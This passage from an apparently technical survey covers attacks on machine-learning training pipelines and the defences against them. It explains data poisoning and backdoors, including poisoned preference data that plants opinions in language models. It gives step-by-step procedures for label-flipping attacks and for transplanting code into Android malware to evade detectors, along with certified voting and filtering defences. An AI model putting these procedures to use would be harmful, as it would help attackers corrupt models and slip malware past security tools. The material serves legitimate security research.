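The method works because the pattern perfectly predicts the target label in the poisoned data, so a model that learns the connection fits that data better. Clean examples do not contain the pattern, so the model's behaviour on them hardly changes.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a special sticker. But their attacker trained the model for the victim, which gives more power than access to the data alone. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands* (2026) tested an attack closer to data access alone, on a speech-command classifier with a sound as the trigger. A few dozen poisoned examples sharply raised the attack's success rate, while accuracy on normal inputs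 stayed at about 94.7%.

Training data access covers only the first three steps. The last step is usually easy for a malware author, who controls the malware. It is harder for an intruder who can edit a hospital's training records but can't influence the scans of future patients. That intruder could instead use a triggerless attack, which targets particular inputs without modifying them.

### What reading the training set provides

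Someone who can only read the training set can still train a surrogate on the same examples and use it to prepare an evasion attack. In the small detector, an attacker who had the six scores and the training rule could calculate the boundary exactly and would not need to allow for error in the surrogate.

Real attackers may have the data without knowing the learning algorithm. Muñoz-González and colleagues treated this as a separate case and tested it with poisoning but not evasion. Poisoned points prepared on one linear model worked about equally well on another but did less harm to the neural network, even though all the models had the same training data. An attacker planning evasion therefore has reason to try several kinds of surrogate. The attacker must also turn a change in the feature vector into a change in a working file, and can't learn how to do that from the training set alone.

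### Filtering out poisoned data

The most direct defence is data sanitisation, in which the defender removes suspicious examples before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters. Two discard points far from the average of their class, one measuring distance in all directions and the other only along the line between the class averages. The third discards points that an initial model fits badly, the fourth discards points that depart from the main directions of variation in the data, and the fifth discards points far from their nearest neighbours.

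These filters stopped the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, because those attacks did not account for defences. The researchers then used two ideas to design attacks that did.

The first is to put the poisoned points close together. The nearest-neighbour filter measured each point's distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. Six nearly identical points all pass, however far they are from the clean data, because each has five close neighbours. Koh and colleagues also proved that clustering need not weaken an attack on common linear classifiers. Against a fixed filter of a suitable shape, copies of two distinct points, one in each class, can have any effect that a more varied set of the same size can have.

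The second idea is to treat the filter as a limit on where poisoned points may go. A few of these points barely move a class average, so the attacker can work out in advance which region the filter will accept and search only there.

One version of the attack avoids most of the computation that the two-level problem requires. The attacker first chooses bad parameters that the defender's training could plausibly reach, then looks for points that would make those parameters the best fit. This version took 27 seconds to reach 17% error on a spam dataset, compared with 286 minutes for an attack that followed the gradient through training.

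The study's strongest attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on the spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, with poison equal to 3% of the clean data. Each filter removed 5% of every class, which was more examples than the attacker had added, but enough poison remained to cause these errors. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's procedure, so these results combine write access with extensive read access. Two image datasets in the same study were harder to attack.

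Jagielski and colleagues had more success with TRIM, a defence for regression. It fits a model to a random subset of the data, keeps the points with the smallest errors, refits the model to those and repeats until the result stops improving. Against their strongest attacks, TRIM kept the error within 1% of an unpoisoned model's.

They also proved a bound that holds for any poison. If the attacker adds one point for every five clean ones, the best possible TRIM solution has at most 1.25 times the original training loss on four fifths of the clean data. The bound doesn't cover the remaining fifth, and the algorithm may not find the best solution. TRIM also needs an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) found that a low estimate leaves poison in, a high one removes useful data, and both raise the error.

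*SAGE* (2026) classifies recent filters by what the defender has to trust. Some rely on all the labels, which an attacker with write access can change. Others need examples verified as clean, from 100 in some methods to 10,000 in De-Pois. The accuracy of De-Pois falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as that set shrinks. Methods that assume neither tend to discard a lot of clean data.

The filter in the speech-command experiment removed over 98% of the poisoned examples in most tests and never more than 8% of the clean data. But in one set of runs, removing 99% still left 54 poisoned examples, and a few dozen can be enough to plant a backdoor. The number of poisoned examples that remain therefore matters more than the percentage removed.

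*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which a defence looks for a difference between clean and poisoned examples, and attackers then reduce that difference while keeping most of the attack's effect. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested six defences against valid but poisoned program files that looked like normal ones to malware detectors. The attack succeeded 92% of the time without a defence, and its success rate stayed close to that for most combinations of detector and defence.

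*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on language models that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. The defender could not filter out the poison even when they knew exactly how the attacker had made it. Draganov and colleagues recommend also examining the trained model, including its internals.

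### Limiting how much each record can do

Another approach limits the effect of poisoned records that get into the training set. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into *k* separate groups, trains a model on each, and has the models vote on every new input. A fixed function of each record's contents determines its group, so inserting or deleting one record changes only one group and at most one vote.

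Suppose ten models vote on a file. Eight vote malicious and two vote benign, and a tie counts as benign. In the worst case, each record the attacker inserts lands in a different group and changes one vote from malicious to benign.

| Inserted records | Malicious votes | Benign votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | Malicious |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | Malicious |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | Malicious |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | Benign, by the tie rule |

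The prediction is certain to survive two insertions. In general, the guaranteed number is

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − *t*) / 2, rounded down

where *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Here that gives (8 − 2 − 1) / 2 = 2.5, which rounds down to 2. If the eight votes had been for benign, the guarantee would be 3, because a tie would leave the result unchanged. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, since the altered record may move to another group. The guarantee, called a certificate, ensures only that the prediction stays the same, and the original prediction may be wrong.

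A certificate can never exceed *k*/2 changes, so large guarantees need many groups. But more groups mean less data for each model. Levine and Feizi's results on three image datasets show the trade-off:

| Dataset | Training images | Groups | Accuracy without attack | Changes that at least half of test images survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
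| MNIST, handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |

With 3,000 groups, each digit model learned from about 20 images and was right only half the time, yet their combined vote was over 93% accurate. Photographs are harder to learn from so few examples. The guarantee for photographs covers only nine changes, while an attacker with a 3% budget could add 1,500 images.

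The same certificates can cover backdoors as long as the pattern alone does not fool models trained on clean data, a condition stated in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). The vote on the altered input then starts out correct, and the attacker has to change enough votes to overturn it.

A later paper, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), tries to get more from the same data by reusing each record in several models in a controlled way. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting schemes of this kind are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

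Researchers have since extended the method. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets stronger guarantees from fewer groups by examining how robust each model is, but the guarantees cover only changed labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) adapts voting to networks of connected records, where the defender has to assume some of the data is clean.

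Voting can also help against far more poisoned data than its guarantee covers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference data (records of which answers people prefer) used to train a small language model. In one test, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against a vote of 20. A certificate from 20 models can cover at most ten changes, so this result is evidence about one attack and doesn't guarantee protection against a better one. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, a vote of only five models, which can guarantee protection against at most two changes, was among the defences that gave limited protection.

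A certificate is most useful against an outsider who can get only a few records into the training set. An intruder with full write access can change thousands of records. One who controls the training host could also replace the voting models.

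## Labels: changing only the answers

Many people can change a model's training labels but not its inputs. Paid annotators are the largest group. ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images, got its labels from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where anyone can sign up for small paid tasks. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) points out that these workers are anonymous and even honest ones make mistakes, so a colluding group could submit false labels without standing out.

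Ordinary users also produce labels. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. Someone with an account on a shared spam filter can report legitimate mail as spam. PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, may prompt users to confirm its classifications of files they submit. The PDFRate user has more than label access, since they also choose the file.

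Software can supply labels too, as the antivirus products did for EMBER2024. In knowledge distillation, a company trains a "student" model on the answers of an existing "teacher" model. Whoever built the teacher controls every label the student learns from, even if the company collected all the inputs itself.

### Choosing which labels to flip

Label flipping means changing some training labels and leaving the inputs alone. With two classes, coded −1 and +1, the attacker faces another two-level problem:

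choose z<sub>1</sub>, …, z<sub>n</sub> to maximise W(D′, θ\*)

where θ\* is the θ that minimises the training loss on the examples (x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>(1 − 2z<sub>i</sub>))

and z<sub>1</sub> + … + z<sub>n</sub> ≤ *k*

Each z<sub>i</sub> is either 0, which leaves the label y<sub>i</sub> unchanged, or 1, which flips it to −y<sub>i</sub>. The attacker can flip at most *k* labels, and W is again the error on a clean dataset D′. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) uses a more general version in which flips count by different amounts toward the limit, because some false labels are riskier to submit than others.

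Gradient ascent can't be applied directly to labels, because a label is either flipped or not and can't be changed slightly. Trying every combination is impractical even for small datasets. There are more than 7 × 10<sup>30</sup> ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, so a computer that tested a billion a second would need over 200 trillion years. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert started such a search on a 12-core workstation and gave up after a month. Picking the best single flip, then the next best, isn't reliable either, because each flip changes the classifier and therefore the value of every other flip.

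Their practical method, ALFA, solves an easier problem. It looks for false labels that the original classifier fits badly but that a classifier trained on the altered data would fit well. The target is a support vector machine, whose loss on an example is max(0, 1 − *y* f(*x*)), where f(*x*) is the classifier's score. The attacker

1. trains a classifier on the clean data and calculates its loss on every example, once with the true label and once with the opposite one
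2. makes a second copy of each example with the opposite label, and gives the two copies weights that add up to 1, with a total weight of at most *k* on the flipped copies
3. chooses the weights that minimise the sum of weight × (new classifier's loss − original classifier's loss)
4. trains a new classifier on the weighted copies and recalculates its losses
5. repeats steps 3 and 4 until the result settles, which usually takes 5 to 10 rounds
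6. flips the labels of the examples whose flipped copies have the most weight, up to the limit of *k*.

Consider an example with the true label +1 and an original score of 2. The original classifier's loss on it is 0 with the true label and 3 with the flipped one. If the new classifier scores the example at −1, its loss is 2 with the true label and 0 with the flipped one. The true copy would then contribute 2 − 0 = 2 to the sum and the flipped copy 0 − 3 = −3, so the attacker benefits from the flip. If the new classifier still scores the example at 2, both copies contribute 0, and the attacker would do better to flip a different label.

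In the first round, ALFA sets all the new losses to 0, so it begins with the examples that the original classifier gets right by the widest margin. Later rounds account for how training responds. The whole calculation took about three seconds for 300 examples.

### Random and chosen flips

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared ALFA with three simpler strategies on artificial data, flipping 20 of 100 training labels each time. A straight line separates the classes in one dataset, and a curve separates them in the other. The table gives the error on clean test points.

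| True boundary and classifier | No flips | Random | Nearest the boundary | Farthest from it | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, linear classifier | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight, non-linear classifier | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Curved, linear classifier | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Curved, non-linear classifier | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

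Random flips largely cancel out, because they pull the boundary in different directions. Chosen flips pull together.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert used ten real datasets to measure how many labels an attacker has to flip before the classifier does no better than guessing. With 200 training examples and a non-linear classifier, the ALFA attack needed the fewest flips on all ten. On one seismic dataset, it had to flip 7.4% of the labels, compared with 24.0% for random flipping.

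For linear classifiers, though, flipping the labels of the examples farthest from the boundary required fewer flipped labels than ALFA on four of the ten datasets and the same number on another. Annotators may have no access to the features or the model, but they can approximate this simpler strategy by giving wrong answers to the easiest questions.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues later tested improved versions of the attack on 500 examples from each of five datasets. With 20% of the labels flipped, the optimised attacks raised the error to almost 50% on most datasets, while random and other simple strategies hardly reached 30%. The attacker in these experiments knew the system and the training data perfectly, so an annotator who sees only one batch of items could not run the same calculation.

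A defence against random label errors may not stop an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) proposed a correction that makes support vector machines less sensitive to wrong labels. When Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tested the corrected classifier, it could handle random flips, but flips chosen by ALFA still greatly degraded its performance.

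### Planting a backdoor through labels alone

The backdoor attack in the previous section puts the attacker's pattern into training examples. Someone who controls only labels can't do that, so the model is never trained on the pattern. But a training image affects the model only through the parameter updates it causes. If mislabelled clean images cause nearly the same updates as patterned images would, the model ends up with nearly the same backdoor.

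Jha and colleagues built an attack called FLIP on this idea. It has three stages:

1. The attacker privately trains an "expert" model with an ordinary backdoor, using images that carry the pattern, and saves its parameters along the way.
2. Starting from a saved set of parameters θ<sub>k</sub>, the attacker takes one training step on a batch that includes patterned images, which gives θ<sub>k+1</sub>. They take another step from the same point on clean versions of those images with adjustable labels, which gives φ<sub>k+1</sub>. They then adjust the labels to shrink the gap between the two results, and repeat this from many saved points.
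3. The adjusted labels are mixtures, such as 60% deer and 40% truck. The attacker ranks the images by how far the leading wrong class exceeds the true one, and changes the labels at the top of the list.

The gap in the second stage is

‖θ<sub>k+1</sub> − φ<sub>k+1</sub>‖² / ‖θ<sub>k+1</sub> − θ<sub>k</sub>‖²

Dividing by the size of the expert's own step keeps the large updates early in training from dominating. The attacker also only has to differentiate through one training step at a time, which avoids most of the computation required by the full two-level problem.

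Jha and colleagues tested three patterns on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The attack was meant to make the model misclassify trucks that carried the pattern. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against a ResNet-32, one type of neural network.

| Labels changed | Faint wave across the image | Small patches in the corners | Three altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (0.3%) | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
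| 300 (0.6%) | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 (1%) | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

With the wave pattern and 1,000 changed labels, accuracy on normal images fell only from 92.38% to 90.68%. Planting a backdoor by relabelling random trucks as the target class took about ten times as many labels, and accuracy dropped quickly.

The attack's success also depends on the network. The same 1,000 flips with the wave pattern succeeded 48.0% of the time on a VGG network. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact network, since 1,500 labels prepared for a ResNet-32 still gave 98% success on a ResNet-18. When the victim retrained the last layer of a large pre-trained vision transformer, success was about 40%. Not knowing all the training images weakened the attack more than not knowing the architecture.

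FLIP changes only labels, but the attacker must be able to read many of the images and control the labels of the particular ones the method selects. A labelling contractor could meet both conditions. A crowd worker who receives a random tenth of the images would control only about 100 of the 1,000 selected labels. As with any backdoor, the attacker also needs a way to put the pattern on a live input.

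Distillation suits the attack better because the teacher labels everything. An ordinary backdoor in the teacher doesn't spread to a student that learns from clean images, so distillation had seemed safe. In one test, the backdoor worked 99.9% of the time in the teacher and 0.2% of the time in the student. Jha and colleagues passed the backdoor reliably to the student with a version of FLIP that keeps the mixed labels from the second stage. These labels don't need to be rounded, because a teacher can return any set of class probabilities.

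### Flipping human preferences

Developers of language models collect a different kind of label, for which an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer usually trains a reward model on these choices and then trains the language model to score well on it. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model. In both cases, flipping a label means swapping the preferred and rejected answers.

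*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes how a compromised training service could corrupt a customer's reward model by changing only the labels. The service searches the customer's preference data for comparisons on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of them, so the reward model learns the wrong preferences on that topic.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out what one flip does to DPO. Their analysis covers log-linear models, which score each answer by a weighted sum of its features. Let *v* be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. Let *s*, between 0 and 1, measure how well the current model agrees with the label, and let β be a setting that controls how strongly training responds to each comparison. The slope of the loss on that pair is

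−β(1 − *s*)*v* with the original label, and β*s v* with the flipped label

The difference is always β*v*. If *s* is 0.8, the slope changes from −0.2β*v* to 0.8β*v*, and if *s* is 0.5, it changes from −0.5β*v* to 0.5β*v*. The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every possible flip before training starts.

To make training produce a chosen model, the attacker needs a set of label flips whose effects add up to a particular vector. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. A greedy shortcut picks the flip whose effect points closest to the required direction, subtracts that effect from the vector, and repeats with the remainder.

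The same reasoning guarantees the defender a minimum number of flips that an attacker will need. Yang and colleagues scale the features so that no flip can shift the slope by more than 2β. If the attacker's target requires a total shift of 3 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 3 / 0.2 = 15 flips.

In a test on 50 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, the greedy method recovered all seven flips of a planted attack in about a seventh of a millisecond. The model trained on the altered data ended up about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the attacker's target. But the researchers had built the target from seven flips, so they knew a solution existed. The result doesn't show how many flips an arbitrary target would take, and log-linear models are much simpler than full language models.

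*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained language models from the Pythia and Qwen families using DPO, with 10% of the pairs poisoned to favour answers with a negative view of AI when the prompt concerned AI. The Pythia model gave the planted answer the higher probability in 6.5% of the poisoned pairs before training and 98.7% afterwards. For Qwen, the figure rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. The models produced such answers to new prompts less reliably, possibly because DPO teaches a model to rank one answer above another, which doesn't make it likely to write the higher-ranked one. The attacker also chose a topic and planted opinions in the pairs, and so had more than label access.

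Preference data that nobody has tampered with already contains many doubtful labels, which could hide an attack. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on two public datasets and reversed every human choice that differed from the model's prediction, 25% of one set and 20% of the other. DPO scores rose from 51.0 to 55.7 and from 59.4 to 60.2 with the reversed labels, so the reversals probably corrected more labels than they spoiled. An attacker who flips 2% of such a dataset adds little to the disagreement already there.

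This noise also harms training by itself. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that ordinary DPO deteriorated quickly as the share of flipped preferences rose, while versions designed for noisy labels deteriorated less. Those flips depended on features of the answers, such as their length, and weren't chosen to do the most damage.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes defending against chosen flips by removing the *K* pairs whose reversal would have the largest effect. The defender can find these pairs without knowing which labels are false, because a flip reverses the direction of *v* without changing its length. Removing them leaves the attacker with weaker flips. However, the defender loses informative comparisons, most of them probably honest, and must guess an upper limit on the number of flips. A softer version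 keeps every pair but gives the influential ones less weight. In tests, removal helped most when the attacker had concentrated on high-impact pairs.

### Certificates against flips

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) offers a guarantee for each prediction of a classifier. The guarantee is based on how a huge number of models would vote on a new input if each were trained on labels that had each been randomly flipped with probability *q*. If the vote is lopsided, a few malicious flips can't change the result, because they barely change the distribution of label sets that the random flips produce.

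With two classes, if a share *p* of the models votes for the winner, the prediction is certain to survive *r* flips as long as

*r* ≤ log(4*p*(1 − *p*)) / (2(1 − 2*q*) log(*q* / (1 − *q*)))

Suppose 99% of the models agree. With *q* = 0.4 the formula gives 19.9, so the certificate covers 19 flips. With *q* = 0.1 it gives 0.9 and covers none. With more random noise, the same majority certifies more flips, but large majorities are harder to get. A calculation that needs more compute certifies about twice as many flips from the same vote.

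Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training all these models by using a linear classifier whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels, which lets them calculate a lower limit on *p* directly. The certificate then holds with certainty because it doesn't depend on a random sample. The features have to come from other data or from a method that ignores the labels, since features learned from poisoned labels could make the classifier worse.

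They tested the method on 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. Simple attacks on an undefended classifier could change more than 99% of its test predictions with at most 23 label flips per prediction. The protected classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips on 81.3% of the test images. On CIFAR-10, it was correct and certified against up to 175 flips on half of the test images, and this share stayed above chance up to 427 flips. Jha and colleagues' wave pattern reached its 99.4% success rate with 1,000 flips, well beyond that range. Protection also lowers accuracy somewhat. On handwritten 1s and 7s, the protected classifier scored 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended one.

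A certificate for 23 flips means that if an attacker changed at most 23 labels in the training set, the prediction is the same as it would have been with the original labels. As with the voting certificates in the previous section, the prediction may still be wrong, and the defender can't use the certificate to check whether the attacker stayed within the limit. It also doesn't cover an attacker who adds examples. But it allows for a separate worst-case attack on every test image, so an attacker who has to use one set of flips against all of them will usually do less damage than the figures suggest.

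### Checking labels before training

A simpler precaution is to have several people label each item and take the majority answer. Suppose a tenth of the workers are colluding, the platform assigns items at random, and everyone else answers correctly. With three workers per item, the colluders outvote the honest worker on

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of items

If 10% of workers collude and a majority vote of three workers decides each label, the colluders control about 2.8% of items, or 28 of the labels in a FLIP attack that called for 1,000 particular ones. With five workers per item, the share falls to 0.9%. But labelling everything three times costs three times as much, and an attacker who registers enough accounts can outvote the honest workers. If 30% of workers collude, they control 21.6% of items with three labels each.

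Joyce and colleagues' rule for labelling malware works in a similar way. It requires the antivirus products to be independent, which is essential because if they copy the same source, an attacker only has to target that source. Repeated labelling doesn't help if someone alters the labels after the vote, and it works less well for preferences, where honest annotators often disagree.

Developers can also recheck a sample of the labels. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) notes that the plainly wrong labels in ordinary backdoor attacks would look suspicious to a human inspector. If 2% of the labels are false, a random sample of 100 contains at least one false label about 87% of the time. Recognising an attack is harder, because a truck labelled as a deer could also be a worker's mistake. Comparing error rates between workers or batches could help, unless the attacker has spread the false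 labels across many accounts.

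## Features: knowing how raw data becomes model input

A system's feature functions process a file or image before the model receives it, so an attacker who changes the file or image controls the model's input only indirectly. An attacker who can run those functions can calculate the result of any change in advance. For example, a malware author can add a digital signature to a program, run EMBER2024's public extraction code on both versions and compare the two lists of 2,568 numbers. Without the code, they would have to submit both versions to the detector and guess from its outputs how the features had changed.

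An attacker who knows only the functions can't tell which of those numbers raise the model's score. To learn that, they also need the model, its scores or a surrogate model.

### The feature store

In the mobile networks that Habler and colleagues analyse, several applications share a feature store. An intruder who alters one stored value, such as a cell's average signal quality, could therefore affect both a model that predicts service quality and a model that chooses a cell for each phone.

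An intruder who can read the feature store and has the matching raw records can work out simple functions, such as an average or a cap, by comparing each record with its stored values. Write access to the store is closer to training data access, because the intruder doesn't need to know the functions.

Habler and colleagues also assign feature data access to a developer whose application runs on the serving host, where the trained model makes its predictions. This developer knows the model's settings and receives its scores. An attacker in this position can calculate a feature vector and then check its score, which makes the serving application a better starting point for evasion than the data-preparation application.

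### Feature space and problem space

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the vectors a model can receive, from the problem space, which contains real objects such as apps. An attacker can often easily find a feature vector that a detector would accept as benign, but there may be no working app with that vector, and the functions that turn apps into vectors usually can't be reversed to produce one.

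The attacker therefore has to search for changes to the real object. Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on this search:

- The attacker can make only certain changes. They may be able to add code to an app, for example, but not remove any safely.
- The object must keep its function, so altered malware must still do its damage.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The changes must survive preprocessing, such as a tool that deletes unused code.

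Let *z* be the original app, φ the feature functions and *x* = φ(*z*) its feature vector. Let f be a score that is negative when the detector accepts the app as benign. The attacker's task is to

choose a sequence of changes T to minimise f(φ(T(*z*))) = f(*x* + δ\* + η)

while meeting all four constraints. Here δ\* is the change that the attacker wanted in the feature vector, and η is the side effect of making it in a real app. For example, a call to a system function may need extra code to set up its inputs, and that code has features of its own.

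Side effects can change which modification an attacker should prefer. Suppose hiding a suspicious web address lowers an app's score by 1, but the code that hides it raises the score by 1. Adding a harmless permission lowers the score by only 0.5 but has no side effect, so it is the better choice.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack is possible only if some permitted change to the feature vector would fool the model. They also prove that an attack is certain to be possible if this condition holds and the attacker can produce every permitted vector with a valid change to the object. An attacker who has the feature extraction functions and the model can check the first condition before editing any code. The second condition rarely holds for software, but it nearly holds for images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately.

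### Moving harmless code into malware

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their approach on DREBIN, an Android malware detector whose features record whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses and other components. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weight over more features. The attacker knew the detector, its features and its training data, and proceeded as follows:

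1. Find the 500 features that count most strongly towards a benign verdict, and look for up to five harmless apps that contain each one.
2. Cut out the code for each feature, along with the code it depends on.
3. Discard any piece whose side effects make it look malicious overall.
4. Choose pieces for a particular malicious app, starting with those that lower its score most, until the predicted score is benign.
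5. Insert the pieces behind conditions that are always false but that analysis tools struggle to resolve, so that the new code never runs.

The dataset contained about 170,000 apps. Every malicious app that the tools rebuilt without an error evaded both detectors. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds in most cases.

The 100% success rate excludes apps that caused errors in the rebuilding tool. The researchers tested function only by installing and starting each app on an emulator, and relied on the never-executed conditions to preserve the rest of its behaviour. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2021) note in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* that altered malware must both run and keep its function. An app that starts normally may no longer do what it did before.

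Scano, Soi and colleagues (*DroidBreaker*, 2026) checked this more closely by running original and altered apps on a physical phone and comparing the system functions each one called. They tested the 2019 attack, both as released and after two repairs, and their own attack, DroidBreaker, which makes smaller changes.

| Attack | Apps built | Ran without crashing | Kept their behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
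| 2019 attack, original code | 4 of 100 against DREBIN, none against Sec-SVM | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 2019 attack, first repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| 2019 attack, both repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The paper's text gives 38 instead of 32 for the repaired attack. With either figure, a sizeable minority of apps evaded the detector but no longer behaved as before. The original failures were partly due to incompatible software versions, so they are stronger evidence of problems in the code than of problems with the idea. Scano and colleagues attribute DroidBreaker's four failures to the tools for unpacking and monitoring apps.

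Side effects were also larger than the 2019 method predicted. Against DREBIN, the predicted average was 5.0 changed features per app, but the actual average was 20.7 because the rebuilding tool imported more code than the attacker had counted. DroidBreaker needed to change only 1.0 feature per app on average. It uses a matrix to record the expected effect of each edit on every feature, so the attacker can account for side effects when choosing edits.

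The same study shows roughly how much the feature functions help an attacker. With the functions and the model, DroidBreaker changed an average of 8.6 app components. Without either, it used the detector's scores and changed 337 on the same dataset, but still evaded DREBIN 94% of the time within 10 queries. The comparison exaggerates the value of the functions, since the better-informed attacker also knew the model's weights and the other attack was allowed up to 300 edits. Still, the results suggest that knowing the functions mainly reduces the number of changes an attack makes and has less effect on whether it succeeds.

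Scano and colleagues also tested commercial products through VirusTotal, with at most 10 queries per app. On average, the share of products that flagged an app fell from 27% to 13%. Re-signing the apps with a new certificate alone reduced it to 22%. About nine of the 70 products still flagged the average altered app, so a system that combines their verdicts could still catch many altered apps.

The two groups disagree about how strict the constraints should be. Pierazzi and colleagues require changes to look plausible and survive the removal of unused code. Scano and colleagues reply that existing learned detectors don't remove such code, that removing it reliably is difficult, and that nobody has tested whether analysts find the transplanted code convincing. An attacker who only has to pass an automatic detector may not need to convince an analyst. But both constraints matter again if a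 vendor starts removing unused code or sending borderline apps to a person.

One defence is a monotonic classifier, in which adding a feature can never make an app look more benign. This stops attackers from disguising malware by adding harmless code. Pierazzi and colleagues report that, in earlier work on Windows malware, this defence reduced detection by 13% on average and caused many false alarms.

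### Backdoors in malware features

Feature functions also help an attacker choose the pattern for a backdoor. Severi and colleagues built patterns from combinations of feature values, using SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among its input features. One version of their attack chooses the pattern like this:

1. Calculate which features push files most strongly towards a benign verdict, using the target model or a surrogate.
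2. Choose one of these features and a value that is common among harmless files.
3. Keep only the files with that value, and repeat the process to choose the next feature.

The attacker then plants the whole combination in harmless programs. Because each value is common among harmless files that share the earlier values, the doctored programs don't stand out. In another version, the attacker chooses rare values, which makes the pattern easier for the model to learn but also easier for a defender to spot.

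With about 1% of the training files poisoned, the stronger attacks got most of the malware carrying the pattern past the detector. But if a vendor trains on 10 million programs, 1% is 100,000 doctored files that the attacker has to get through collection and filtering.

The attacker must also be able to set the chosen values in a real program. Severi and colleagues could safely edit only a small fraction of the features, such as version numbers in the file header, which limited their choice of patterns. The attack is still possible, since the one in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* succeeded with valid program files.

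### Images that change when a system shrinks them

An image classifier usually needs inputs of a fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so the system shrinks larger images first. This step is a feature function too. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, used it to turn a picture of a sheep into a picture of a wolf before it reached the model.

The attack works because many scaling methods use only some of the original pixels. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), an early account of the attack, gives the example of shrinking a 4-by-4 image to 2-by-2, with each new pixel copied from the nearest original one. The result depends on only four of the 16 original pixels, so an attacker can change the other 12 without affecting it.

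Let S be the image that people should see and T the smaller image that the model should receive. The attacker looks for the smallest change Δ that produces T:

minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε at every pixel

Here ε is the permitted error. The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the output size, but nothing about the model or its training data.

*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the weakness with a row of nine pixels that is scaled down to two. Under bilinear scaling, which averages nearby pixels, the first output is the mean of pixels 3 and 4 and the second is a copy of pixel 7, so the other six pixels have no effect.

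Suppose all nine pixels have a brightness of 200, and the attacker wants the model to receive two pixels with a brightness of 20. They only have to darken pixels 3, 4 and 7. The table compares the result with area scaling, which averages every pixel in each half of the row.

| Original row | Bilinear output | Area output |
|---|---|---|
| 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 | 200, 200 | 200, 200 |
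| 200, 200, 20, 20, 200, 200, 20, 200, 200 | 20, 20 | 120, 160 |

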